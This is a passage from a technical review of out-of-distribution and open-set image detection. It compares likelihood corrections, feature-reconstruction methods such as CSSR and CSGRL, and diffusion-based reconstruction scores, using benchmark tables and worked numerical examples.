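with both terms in bits per dimension. A higher score means a more unusual image. The compressor acts as a general-purpose model of images that assigns the probability 2 to the power of minus the file size, so S is a likelihood ratio between that model and the trained one.

For example, Glow's averages correspond to 10,641 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 7,339 for a house number. Suppose the compressor uses 13,800 bits for the photograph and 8,900 for the house number (these two sizes are made up). Subtracting the compressor's sizes from Glow's gives −3,159 bits for the photograph and −1,561 for the house number. Dividing by 3,072 gives S = −1.03 and S = −0.51, so a threshold of −0.75 rejects only the house number, even though Glow assigns it the higher likelihood.

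The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF, a modern format, as the compressor. PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN.

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
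| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes the reversal on SVHN, but how well it works depends on the compressor. In another comparison using Glow, the AUROC was 0.787 with PNG and 0.974 with JPEG2000. When Glow was trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF but only 0.493, about chance, with JPEG2000. A developer without examples of unknowns would have no sure way to choose a compressor.

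### Images that are too likely

Another view is that a detector should also reject images whose likelihood is unusually high. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all random samples lie about 55 units (√3,072) away, so a point at the origin would be quite unlike them. Statisticians call the region that contains nearly all the samples the typical set. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, uses this idea to explain how flows can assign high likelihoods to unfamiliar data. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that other researchers dispute this explanation and attribute the high likelihoods to errors in the estimated density.

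Serrà and colleagues tried a simple version that scores an image by how far its log-likelihood is from the average, in either direction. With Glow, this reached an AUROC of 0.845 on SVHN, but only 0.576 on CIFAR-100 and 0.458 on faces. The score can't detect unknown images whose likelihoods are near the average.

### Backgrounds, neighbouring pixels and shared features

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the reversal to backgrounds. In a PixelCNN++ trained on clothing, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and digits have more black around them than clothes do. To remove this effect, they train a second model on images in which random pixels have been replaced, typically 10% to 20% of them. This destroys the objects but leaves the general statistics of the background. The score is

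log p(x) − log p_background(x).

If both models give the background about the same probability, it cancels and leaves the part due to the object.

The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits and from 0.095 to 0.930 for SVHN. For bacterial DNA, where the likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C, it raised the AUROC for detecting newly discovered classes of bacteria from 0.626 to 0.755. But the background model needs tuning, and for the SVHN test Ren and colleagues tuned it using greyscale CIFAR-10 images as stand-in unknowns. Havtorn and colleagues cite a test in which the same method, applied to a VAE, reached an AUROC of only 0.265 on SVHN.

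Kirichenko and colleagues look for the cause inside the flow. Each layer of a typical flow leaves half of its input values unchanged and transforms each remaining value x by

y = (x + t) exp(s),

where a network computes t and s from the unchanged half. The log-likelihood includes the sum of all the s values, so training favours large ones. But large values of y make the final code improbable. The layer can have a large s and a small y only if −t is close to x, so it learns to predict pixels from their neighbours.

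Suppose a flow predicts 0.49 for a pixel in a patch of sky, and the actual value is 0.50. The remainder is 0.01, and multiplying it by 100 gives 1, an ordinary value for a standard normal code. This adds log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits to the log-likelihood. In fur the prediction might miss by 0.2, so the flow can multiply the remainder by only 5, which adds 2.3 bits. A flow's likelihood therefore depends on a kind of reconstruction error, but the flow reconstructs pixels from their neighbours instead of from a short code. A flow trained only on clothing predicted the pixels of digits accurately.

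Making the prediction harder should then reduce the problem, and it did. When Kirichenko and colleagues put a narrow bottleneck in the network that computes s and t, clothing received higher likelihoods than digits. For a flow trained on faces, the bottleneck narrowed the gap, but SVHN still received slightly higher likelihoods than faces. They also trained flows to lower the likelihood of one particular unknown dataset. A flow trained on CIFAR-10, with faces as the unknown dataset, learned to reject faces but still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Methods that train on synthetic unknowns may likewise fail to reject other kinds of unknowns.

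Havtorn and colleagues make a broader version of the argument with hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of codes. They trained one on clothing and another on digits, and found that the two networks' features were strongly correlated in the early layers and less so in later ones. A network trained on complex images learns a wide range of low-level features, which are also enough for simple images, but one trained on simple images learns too few to describe complex ones. This explains the asymmetry without assuming anything about flows.

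Havtorn and colleagues test how much of an image the higher codes can explain by discarding the lowest k codes and sampling replacements from what the higher codes predict. With all its codes, a model trained on CIFAR-10 used 3.74 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.62 for SVHN. With the two lowest codes replaced, it used 54.3 and 64.0, so the unknown dataset now needed more bits, as it should. The rejection score is the difference between the log-likelihood bounds with the lowest codes kept and with them replaced. It reached an AUROC of 0.984 on digits and, with a larger model, 0.891 on SVHN. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the k that worked best for each unknown dataset. The method may also reject unusual known images. In a model of faces, reconstructions from higher codes turned sunglasses into ordinary glasses and then removed them.

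### Likelihoods computed on learned features

If low-level detail dominates the likelihood of pixels, one could instead compute the likelihood of a classifier's features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.060 on pixels to 0.733 on features.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood is the best possible detector if the unknowns are uniformly distributed. The best score in general is the ratio p_known(x)/p_unknown(x), and a uniform distribution makes the denominator constant. However, an image drawn uniformly from pixel space is random noise, which Glow already detects perfectly. Real unknowns such as house numbers are concentrated among smooth images, so the denominator can't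 be ignored.

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. A diffusion model trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. They then compared three encoders trained without labels, using ImageNet as the known data. The last column gives results when the distance to the nearest training features is used instead of the diffusion model's likelihood.

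| Encoder | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of four sets | Average, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.891 | 0.414 | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO | 0.966 | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.932 | 0.931 |

The cleanest comparison is between MAE and DINO, which share an architecture and a set of training images. MAE learns by reconstructing the pixels in hidden parts of an image, while DINO learns to give different crops of an image similar features. MAE's features work well for detecting unfamiliar textures but do worse than chance on iNaturalist's nature photographs. The choice of encoder matters far more than the choice of density model, since nearest-neighbour distances do about as well as the diffusion model's likelihoods. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines several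 encoders because the type of shift is unknown in advance.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) still applies the flow to pixels but first perturbs each image, more strongly the less it resembles stored training images. This corrects the order of the likelihoods even when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image. In that case, the information must come from the comparison with stored images, and the likelihood only reflects how strong the perturbation was.

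### New classes from the same dataset

In the common open-set benchmark, most known and unknown classes come from one dataset and have similar low-level statistics. This makes a reversal as large as SVHN's unlikely, but it also removes the differences that the corrections use. Results on CIFAR-100, which closely resembles CIFAR-10, suggest how well the corrected scores work without those differences. Serrà and colleagues compared test images with training images. PixelCNN++ had a corrected AUROC of 0.535 on CIFAR-100, barely above its 0.514 on new CIFAR-10 images. Glow had 0.736 on CIFAR-100, but 0.618 on new CIFAR-10 images. Serrà and colleagues caution that some CIFAR-100 categories overlap with CIFAR-10's.

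Representing an image's class does little to reduce a model's training loss. Giving a perfect model the label of each CIFAR-10 image, which is one of ten classes, would save at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per image on average, out of more than 10,000. Differences in smoothness between images can account for thousands of bits.

Classes within a single dataset can still differ in simplicity, which causes smaller reversals. Yoon and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder scored far below chance when the held-out digit was 1, which is about as simple as a digit can be. Colour can also help distinguish a class. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) describes a detector that only counts blue pixels and separates CIFAR-10's aeroplanes from the other classes with an AUROC of 0.68.

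Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should respond to new objects and ignore changes in camera or compression. They recommend testing it by holding out each class of a dataset in turn. Their simple colour model fell almost to chance on this test. An ordinary classifier with a softmax threshold did better, reaching an average precision of 34.9% on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%. Results ranged from 14.1% when cars were held out to 49.1% for deer. Also training the classifier to predict image rotations raised the average to 40.2%.

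Finer distinctions were harder. When one of six kinds of spider was held out, the softmax threshold's average precision was 21.2%, against 16.7% by chance. For six kinds of fungus, it was 42.6% against the same 16.7%. The tests show that new classes remain partly detectable when low-level statistics are similar. Because all these detectors were classifiers, it is still unclear from these tests whether likelihood or reconstruction error would detect the new classes.

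Even this protocol leaves some shortcuts. Ahmed and Courville point out that photographs of race cars usually show a racetrack, and that ringneck snakes often appear in someone's hand because they are small.

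## CSSR and class-wise models: reconstructing features instead of pixels

If pixel errors depend too much on smoothness and texture, a model can reconstruct features instead. Features are numbers that a trained classifier computes from an image, and they should reflect its class more than its texture. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives each known class a small autoencoder that learns to rebuild the features of that class. The method, CSSR, assigns an image to the class whose autoencoder rebuilds its features with the least error, and uses that error to help decide whether to reject the image.

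### The case for features

Huang and colleagues criticise pixel autoencoders for two reasons. First, to reconstruct a photograph of a deer, the network must also encode the grass behind it, which doesn't help it recognise deer and can make classification worse. Second, a single autoencoder for all known classes may also reconstruct inputs that fall between them, as Bouman and Heskes found with hybrids of 0 and 1. Using a separate autoencoder for each class makes this less likely.

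Zhou (2022) also argues, in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that restricting the codes of known images to a small region makes it easier to detect codes outside that region, whose images the decoder may happen to rebuild well. A code that is too restricted can't hold the detail of a photograph, but features contain less detail and so need less room.

### How CSSR works

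The backbone, an ordinary image network, turns the image into a feature vector z. The autoencoder A_i of class i compresses z to 64 numbers and expands them again. Both steps are linear, with a tanh function between them and no bias terms. CSSR measures the error as a sum of absolute differences and feeds it into a softmax:

d_i(z) = ‖z − A_i(z)‖₁, P(i | z) = exp(−γ d_i) / Σ_j exp(−γ d_j), with γ = 0.1.

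The backbone produces one feature vector for each position in a coarse grid over the image. CSSR computes the probabilities at every position and averages them. Training minimises −log P for the correct class and adjusts the backbone and all the autoencoders together. Unlike CSSR, C2AE does not use the reconstruction errors to choose the class.

CSSR has no separate reconstruction loss, and its softmax depends only on differences between errors, so adding 100 to every error would not change the softmax output. Training therefore pushes the correct class's autoencoder to reconstruct the features with a lower error than the others, but that error can still be large.

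One reason for using absolute errors is that squared errors would push features past the point that is meant to represent their class. Suppose there is one feature, z, and the points 0 and 4 represent two classes. With squared errors, the advantage of the class at 0 is (z − 4)² − z² = 16 − 8z, which keeps growing as z falls below 0. With absolute errors, the advantage is 4 for every z at or below 0, so lowering z further doesn't reduce the loss. Huang and colleagues prove that, with one point per class and absolute errors, no position gives a class a higher probability than its own point. But other positions can give the same probability, so in this example the loss wouldn't pull back a feature at −100.

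### A two-class example

Suppose the known classes are the digits 0 and 1, and the backbone produces four features. Following a simplification from Huang and colleagues, let the autoencoder for 0 copy the first two features and return zero for the last two, and let the autoencoder for 1 copy the last two and return zero for the first two. The size of a feature vector z is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, ‖z‖₁.

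| Image | Features | Error under "0" | Error under "1" | Size | Error "1" / size | Error "1" / size² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 1 | 1, 1, 20, 30 | 50 | 2 | 52 | 0.04 | 0.0007 |
| A 7 | 0.5, 0.5, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

CSSR assigns both images to class 1, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.55. But the 7 has the smaller reconstruction error, so a threshold on the raw error would reject the ordinary 1 first.

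Huang and colleagues observed this problem in practice. Joint training trains the backbone to activate only the features of an image's own class, since any others add to the error. The backbone isn't trained to respond strongly to unknown classes, so unknown images tend to produce small features, which have small errors. For features near zero, the autoencoders are almost linear, so halving the features roughly halves the error. Dividing the error by the size of the features removes this effect. CSSR then divides by the size again, because small features are also a sign of an unknown class. The rejection score is d_c / ‖z‖₁², where c is the predicted class.

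Pixel autoencoders have the same weakness with low-contrast images. Zhou gives the extreme case of an image of zeros, which an autoencoder without bias terms reconstructs perfectly, and also normalises the error by the size of the input. Reconstructing features instead of pixels doesn't remove the dependence on scale, but it makes scale more useful. Low contrast doesn't indicate what a photograph shows, but weak features suggest that it contains few of the patterns the network has learned to detect.

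The full system also uses two scores that don't involve reconstruction. One measures how strongly the image activates the features that its predicted class usually activates, and the other compares which features are active together. CSSR standardises all three scores, sums them with equal weights, and sets the threshold to accept 95% of known images.

### What the reconstruction error contributes

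The most direct test of the idea would be to train the same class autoencoders once on pixels and once on features, but Huang and colleagues did not do this. They cite earlier work in which a flow detected unknowns better from learned features than from pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar, but a flow is a different kind of model from an autoencoder.

They compared the parts of the rejection score on ImageNet-30, with ten classes as known and the other 20 as unknown. The AUROCs below come from one split.

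| Rejection score | Plain classifier | CSSR |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.935 | – |
| Size of features | 0.393 | 0.915 |
| Error / size | – | 0.913 |
| Error / size² | – | 0.948 |
| Usual features of the class | 0.925 | 0.955 |
| Features active together | 0.871 | 0.946 |
| All three CSSR scores | – | 0.953 |

The relative reconstruction error does worse on its own than the plain classifier's softmax confidence. It becomes useful in combination with feature size, but the best single score uses no reconstruction error. Feature size changes the most, from worse than chance in the plain classifier to informative in CSSR. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the autoencoders shape the backbone during training, and less from measuring their errors afterwards.

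A larger test used 100 ImageNet classes as known and 900 as unknown, with error divided by squared size as the only score. CSSR raised the AUROC of Huang and colleagues' own baseline from 0.910 to 0.937. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the share of unknowns rejected rose from 52% to 62%. Closed-set accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, at 95.3% against 95.1% for the baseline, but training on all of ImageNet took 225 hours instead of 140.

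Huang and colleagues ran another experiment that is relevant to low-level statistics. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the resized LSUN and ImageNet images, which contain artefacts, and on the corrected versions by Tack and colleagues. They also varied whether the network averages over positions before or after the softmax.

| Unknown images | Plain, averaged before | Plain, averaged after | CSSR, averaged before | CSSR, averaged after |
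|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, with artefacts | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| LSUN, corrected | 0.923 | 0.929 | 0.897 | 0.962 |
| ImageNet, with artefacts | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| ImageNet, corrected | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.895 | 0.953 |

When both models average before the softmax, CSSR beats the plain classifier on the images with artefacts but loses to it on the corrected ones. Reconstructing features evidently doesn't stop a detector from responding to resizing artefacts. The standard version of CSSR, which averages after the softmax, beats the plain classifier on all four sets, so the artefacts can't explain its whole advantage. But they make its F1 scores on the old sets (0.909 to 0.941, compared with 0.720 to 0.749 for CROSR) hard to interpret.

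### Giving each class a region of latent space

*Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (CGDL), by Sun, Yang and colleagues, still reconstructs pixels but gives each class its own part of the latent space. Each class k has a normal distribution with its own learned mean, in place of a VAE's single standard normal distribution. Training pulls the codes of each class towards that class's distribution, while a classification loss keeps the classes apart. After training, CGDL fits a Gaussian to the codes of each class's correctly classified training images, with mean m_kj and standard deviation σ_kj in dimension j.

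At test time CGDL applies two thresholds. It rejects an image if the pixel reconstruction error is higher than for 95% of training images, or if the code is too improbable under every class. With Φ as the cumulative standard normal distribution, the probability for class k is

P_k(z) = 1 − Π_j [2Φ(|z_j − m_kj| / σ_kj) − 1],

and at least one class must reach 0.5.

The product in this formula is the probability inside a box centred on the class mean, with the code at one corner. If the code matches the mean in even one dimension, the box has no volume and P_k is 1, however far away the code is in the other 31 dimensions. In two dimensions, the test would accept a code that is three standard deviations from the mean along one axis and matches it along the other, but reject a closer code 1.5 standard deviations away along both axes, because P_k would be 1 − 0.87² = 0.25.

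Sun and colleagues tested the parts of CGDL on CIFAR-100, with 15 known classes and between 15 and 85 unknown ones. Rejecting by pixel reconstruction error alone gave the lowest F1 of all the versions, below even a softmax threshold. The density test did much better, but only with extra "ladder" connections between encoder and decoder. Adding the reconstruction error to it improved results slightly more.

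*Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an extended paper, reports the opposite for an adversarial autoencoder, which shapes the codes with a discriminator instead of the VAE's penalty. Reconstruction error alone improved on a softmax threshold much more than the density test did. The proposed explanation is that the adversarial model has a training phase devoted to reconstruction, whereas the VAE has to balance reconstruction against its other losses. The data may also matter, since this test apparently used handwritten digits and letters instead of photographs. However, the adversarial model's errors also separated known from unknown classes more clearly when both models were trained on CIFAR-10's animals and had to reject its vehicles (F1 of 0.697, against 0.655 for the VAE). Reconstruction error can therefore be the worst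 or the most useful part of a detector, depending on how the autoencoder is trained and perhaps on the images.

In *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Cao, Luo and Klabjan also train a VAE to rebuild pixels and group its codes by class, but ignore the reconstruction error at test time. Each class can have several clusters, which suits a class such as "vehicles" that contains both cars and trucks. The simpler of their two rejection rules is a threshold on the distance from the code to the nearest cluster centre. The other divides this distance by the average distance to all the other centres:

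U = d_nearest / average of the other distances.

With centres at 0 and 10, codes at 4 and −4 are equally far from the nearest centre, but U is 4/6 = 0.67 for the code at 4 and 4/14 = 0.29 for the one at −4. A threshold of 0.5 on U rejects only the code at 4, which lies between the classes. This helps reject codes that interpolate between classes, which a distance threshold treats no more strictly than other codes at the same distance.

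With U, F1 was on average 3.9% higher than CROSR's on Fashion-MNIST and 61% higher on CIFAR-10, where CROSR also used nearest centres instead of its Weibull fit. Both systems set their thresholds on validation images that included the unknown classes, which would not be available in a real deployment. The experiments don't include a version trained without the decoder, so it is unclear how much reconstruction contributes to the clusters.

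### An autoencoder for the unknown

*Class-Specific Semantic Generation and Reconstruction Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, IJCAI 2024) adds an autoencoder to CSSR and trains it to reconstruct synthetic unknowns. The method, CSGRL, generates these unknowns as feature vectors instead of images. For each known class, a generator turns noise into features near the edge of the class. The model still assigns these features to the class, but their reconstruction error is around or above the largest error for real members.

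CSGRL combines the smallest error among the known classes, d_known, with the error of the extra autoencoder, d_unknown. After standardising both, it computes

S = −α d_known + (1 − α) d_unknown,

and rejects the image if S is too low. Ignoring the standardisation, suppose that an ordinary 1 has d_known = 2 and d_unknown = 12, while an unusual 7 near the edge of the class has 3 and 4. The known errors are almost the same, but with α = 0.5 the scores are 5 and 0.5.

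Liu and colleagues expect images very unlike the known classes to have large known errors, but Huang and colleagues found that unknowns can have small known errors because their features are weak. The extra autoencoder may help with these unknowns too, since weak features also give a small d_unknown, which lowers S.

Liu and colleagues ran ablations on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Removing the generators lowered AUROC, and also removing the unknown error from the score lowered it further. The next table compares the class-wise methods on the common benchmark. Its second column comes from Guo and colleagues, who ran CGDL's published code on the splits of Neal and colleagues.

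| Setting | CGDL, original | CGDL, rerun | CSSR | CSGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.935 | 0.896 | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.903 | 0.681 | 0.913 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.959 | 0.794 | 0.963 | – |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.950 | 0.794 | 0.962 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 0.762 | 0.653 | 0.823 | 0.823 |

In the rerun, CGDL loses its advantage on CIFAR-10 and scores 0.677, the same as the 2018 softmax threshold. C2AE's figures dropped sharply in a similar way. The improvement from CGDL to CSSR therefore can't safely be attributed to reconstructing features, especially since CSSR also uses a stronger backbone. The comparison between CSSR and CSGRL is fairer because they share splits, backbones and data augmentation. Adding the second error improves results on CIFAR-10 but not on TinyImageNet.

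### What the features may have lost

CSSR's backbone learns only from the known classes, so CROSR's argument about discarded information applies to it. If the backbone drops the bar of a 7, the image may produce exactly the features of an ordinary 1, (1, 1, 20, 30), and CSSR would then accept it. C2AE would at least compare its output with the original pixels, which still contain the bar. Joint training could make the backbone discard more information, because it can reduce the reconstruction error by dropping any detail that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

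Huang and colleagues' main evidence on this point is the average activation of each feature on CIFAR-10, split into six known and four unknown classes. Each known class strongly activates some features, while the unknown classes activate all of them weakly, and more weakly than they do in a plain classifier. This shows that most unknowns lack familiar features, but not that the network has kept the unfamiliar ones. An unknown that has the familiar features as well as something new could still be accepted as a known class. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss such cases, and reports fewer misses after adding a measure of what the familiar features leave unexplained.

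CSSR's mistakes fit this account. Among the unknown images it most confidently accepted as aircraft, sailboats were the most common. Huang and colleagues attribute this confusion to similar backgrounds and textures, so the features evidently still encoded the background.

A test with a frozen backbone is more reassuring. Huang and colleagues froze the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and trained only the final layer, either as a plain classifier or as CSSR. With nature photographs from iNaturalist as the unknowns, the AUROC was 0.872 for the plain classifier and 0.938 for CSSR. Both used the same features, so the features must have contained evidence that the softmax confidence did not reflect. However, the backbone was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the paper is inconsistent about whether 100 or 1,000 of them counted as known. If it was 100, the features benefited from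 training on 900 additional classes.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the loss to the trained weights. Small weights shrink features that don't help to separate the known classes, although those features may help to identify an unknown. COSTARR therefore uses the features from before and after this weighting, and its ablations show that both are needed. This can recover evidence that is still present just before the weighting, but if an earlier layer has already removed the bar of the 7, no score computed from later features can recover it.

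## Diffusion models as reconstructors

A classifier's features may lose the evidence that an image belongs to an unknown class before a detector can use it. Diffusion models work from the pixels instead. To score a test image, one adds noise to it, removes the noise with a model trained only on images of known classes, and measures how much the result differs from the original.

These methods are OOD detectors. They learn from known images without class labels and decide only whether an image is unfamiliar, so an open-set system would still need a classifier to label the images they accept. Most of their tests treat one whole dataset as known and another as unknown, so the unknown images differ from the known ones in low-level statistics as well as in class.

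### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

Adding noise at level t turns an image x into

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. Suppose the model has learned the digits 0 to 5 and the test image is a 7. Light noise leaves the bar of the 7 visible, so the model may keep it and rebuild the image well. Heavier noise can hide the bar but leave the long stroke, and the model may then draw a 1, with a large error where the bar used to be. If the noise hides everything, the model draws a random known digit, and even a real 1 gets a large error.

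The best noise level depends on the data, as does the best code size for an autoencoder. Unlike the code size, the noise level can be changed between tests without retraining the model. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) therefore reconstructs each test image from 100 noise levels, spread evenly over the 1,000 used in training, instead of choosing one. Even with a fast sampler, this takes 5,050 runs of the network per image.

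Graham and colleagues compare each reconstruction with the original by mean squared error and by LPIPS, a perceptual distance. LPIPS passes both images through AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs, and measures how much the network's internal features differ between them. This distance agrees well with human judgements of similarity. Each image has 100 reconstructions, so it gets 200 distances. They express each distance in standard deviations from its average on held-out known images, and use the mean of these 200 values as the rejection score.

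The table gives AUROCs for this detector, for an ordinary autoencoder, and for a diffusion model that uses the squared error at a single noise level.

| Known images | Unknown images | Autoencoder | One noise level | 100 noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.979 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.753 | 0.602 | 0.685 |
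| CIFAR-10 | Upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.542 | 0.632 |
| Celebrity faces | Upside-down faces | 0.532 | 0.781 | 0.933 |

The autoencoder's score of 0.032 shows that the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal, familiar from likelihoods, also affects reconstruction error. The detector with 100 noise levels removes the reversal, but it also adds LPIPS, a perceptual distance, so the table doesn't show whether the extra noise levels or LPIPS removed it.

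The upside-down images don't introduce a new class, but they are informative because turning a picture upside down leaves its contrast, colours and smoothness unchanged. An AUROC of 0.933 for upside-down faces means the detector responds to more than these statistics, at least when the known images share a layout. The CIFAR-10 photographs vary much more, and the score for their upside-down copies is only 0.632.

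### Hiding half of the image

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LMD (Lift, Map, Detect), which removes information by dividing the image into an 8 × 8 checkerboard and hiding every other square. The diffusion model then fills in the hidden squares, which start as pure noise. After each denoising step, LMD puts the original pixels back into the visible squares, with noise added to match that step, so the model has to make the new content fit its surroundings.

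The size of the hidden area matters for the same reason as the amount of noise. If LMD hid the whole image, the result would be unrelated to the original, and if it hid very little, it would reconstruct almost any image accurately. The checkerboard mask leaves some visible context next to every hidden square. LMD swaps the hidden and visible squares at each attempt, so every part of the image, including any distinctive detail, is hidden in one of every two attempts. It makes ten attempts and takes the median LPIPS distance, because the filling is random and occasionally gives an unusually good or bad result.

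With a model trained on faces, LMD separated 100 faces from 100 ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.991, using one reconstruction attempt per image. The filled-in faces looked almost identical to the originals, while the filled-in ImageNet photographs were locally incoherent. When SVHN was the unknown dataset, noisy artefacts nearly covered the digits.

This last observation is surprising, since a smooth house number should be easy to fill in. It suggests that LMD can detect SVHN because the model damages these images and LPIPS measures the damage. The evidence that the model replaces unfamiliar objects with familiar ones is much weaker. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, LMD's AUROC on CIFAR-100 is only about 0.6.

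### Projecting the image twice

The result is weak partly because the background can dominate the distance. In *Projection Regret*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) observe that a diffusion model can turn any image into a similar image of a known class with much the same background, which they call a projection. The perceptual distance between an image and its projection should reveal a change of object, but it also includes any changes to the background.

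To cancel the background's share, they project the projection again. In outline, the score is

d(x, Πx) − d(Πx, ΠΠx),

where Π is the projection and d the perceptual distance. Suppose a model trained on CIFAR-10 receives a photograph of a dolphin in a calm sea. The first projection turns the dolphin into a ship and redraws the water, for a distance of 0.35. The second keeps the ship and redraws the water again, for a distance of 0.22. A known ship in a rough sea has distances of 0.40 and 0.39, because its waves are hard to redraw both times. A threshold on the first distance would reject the ship before the dolphin. Subtracting the second distance leaves 0.13 for the dolphin and 0.01 for the ship, which corrects the order. (These distances are made up.)

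The correction works only if the first projection changes the object. If the model rebuilds the dolphin as a dolphin, the two distances are about equal and the score is near zero. A model trained on varied photographs may well do this, for the same reasons an autoencoder can rebuild things absent from its training data.

### When unknown images are easier to denoise

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain exactly when squared reconstruction error fails. For any noisy image, the best possible denoiser returns the average of the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. Let D_p be the best denoiser for known images and D_q the best one for unknown images. A detector has only D_p, while D_q serves the analysis. Three averages matter:

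- V_p is the mean squared error of D_p on known images.
- V_q is the mean squared error of D_q on unknown images.
- M is the mean squared difference between the outputs of D_p and D_q on noisy unknown images.

When the detector applies D_p to an unknown image x, its error is

x − D_p = (x − D_q) + (D_q − D_p).

Squaring this produces a cross term, but that term averages to zero because D_q is the mean of x given the noisy image. The mean error on unknown images is therefore V_q + M, and

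mean error on unknowns − mean error on knowns = (V_q − V_p) + M.

M measures the penalty for using the wrong denoiser and is never negative. The difference V_q − V_p compares how hard each kind of image is to denoise, even for a denoiser trained on that kind. If unknown images are easy enough to denoise, this difference outweighs M, and the detector rates them as more likely to be known than the known images.

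Take an "image" with one pixel, measured from the average brightness. Known values have a variance of 4, unknown values have a variance of 1, and both are Gaussian with a mean of 0. The noise also has a variance of 1. For a noisy value y, the best denoisers are D_p = 0.8y and D_q = 0.5y. Their errors on their own data are V_p = 0.80 and V_q = 0.50. Since y has a variance of 2 for unknown values, M = (0.8 − 0.5)² × 2 = 0.18. The gap is

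(0.50 − 0.80) + 0.18 = −0.12,

so the mean error is 0.68 for unknown values and 0.80 for known ones.

In this example, the expected error for a value x is 0.04x² + 0.64. It depends only on how far x is from the average brightness, so the detector measures contrast. If the unknown values had a mean of 2 instead of 0, their mean error would rise to 0.84 and the order would be correct again. The order reverses only if the unknown images vary less than the known ones around a similar average, a relation Nalisnick and colleagues found between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

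The decomposition also corrects an argument in an earlier paper. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that a denoiser's error must be larger, on average, on unfamiliar inputs. Its proof compares two denoisers on the same data. In the example, D_p does have a larger error than D_q on unknown values, 0.68 against 0.50. But a detector compares D_p's error on two different datasets, and that error is smaller on the unknown values. Shoushtari is a co-author of both papers.

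Javid and colleagues measured the terms for real networks by training an extra denoiser on SVHN. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the known data, the mismatch term offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage SVHN gets from being easier to denoise. The sum of the estimated terms was within about 8% of the observed gap, so the formula describes trained networks quite well even though it assumes perfect ones.

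Likelihoods from diffusion models have a related weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) finds that image complexity strongly affects them. To correct for this, the paper compares the part of the likelihood bound that comes from light noise with the bound over all noise levels.

### Unknowns that lie between known classes

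An unknown class that lies halfway between known ones can also be easy to rebuild, but not when the noise is low. Suppose known values are −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the unknown value is 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the denoiser nearly always recovers the correct known value, so its mean squared error on known values is almost 0. It pushes the unknown value towards −1 or +1, which gives an error of 0.81.

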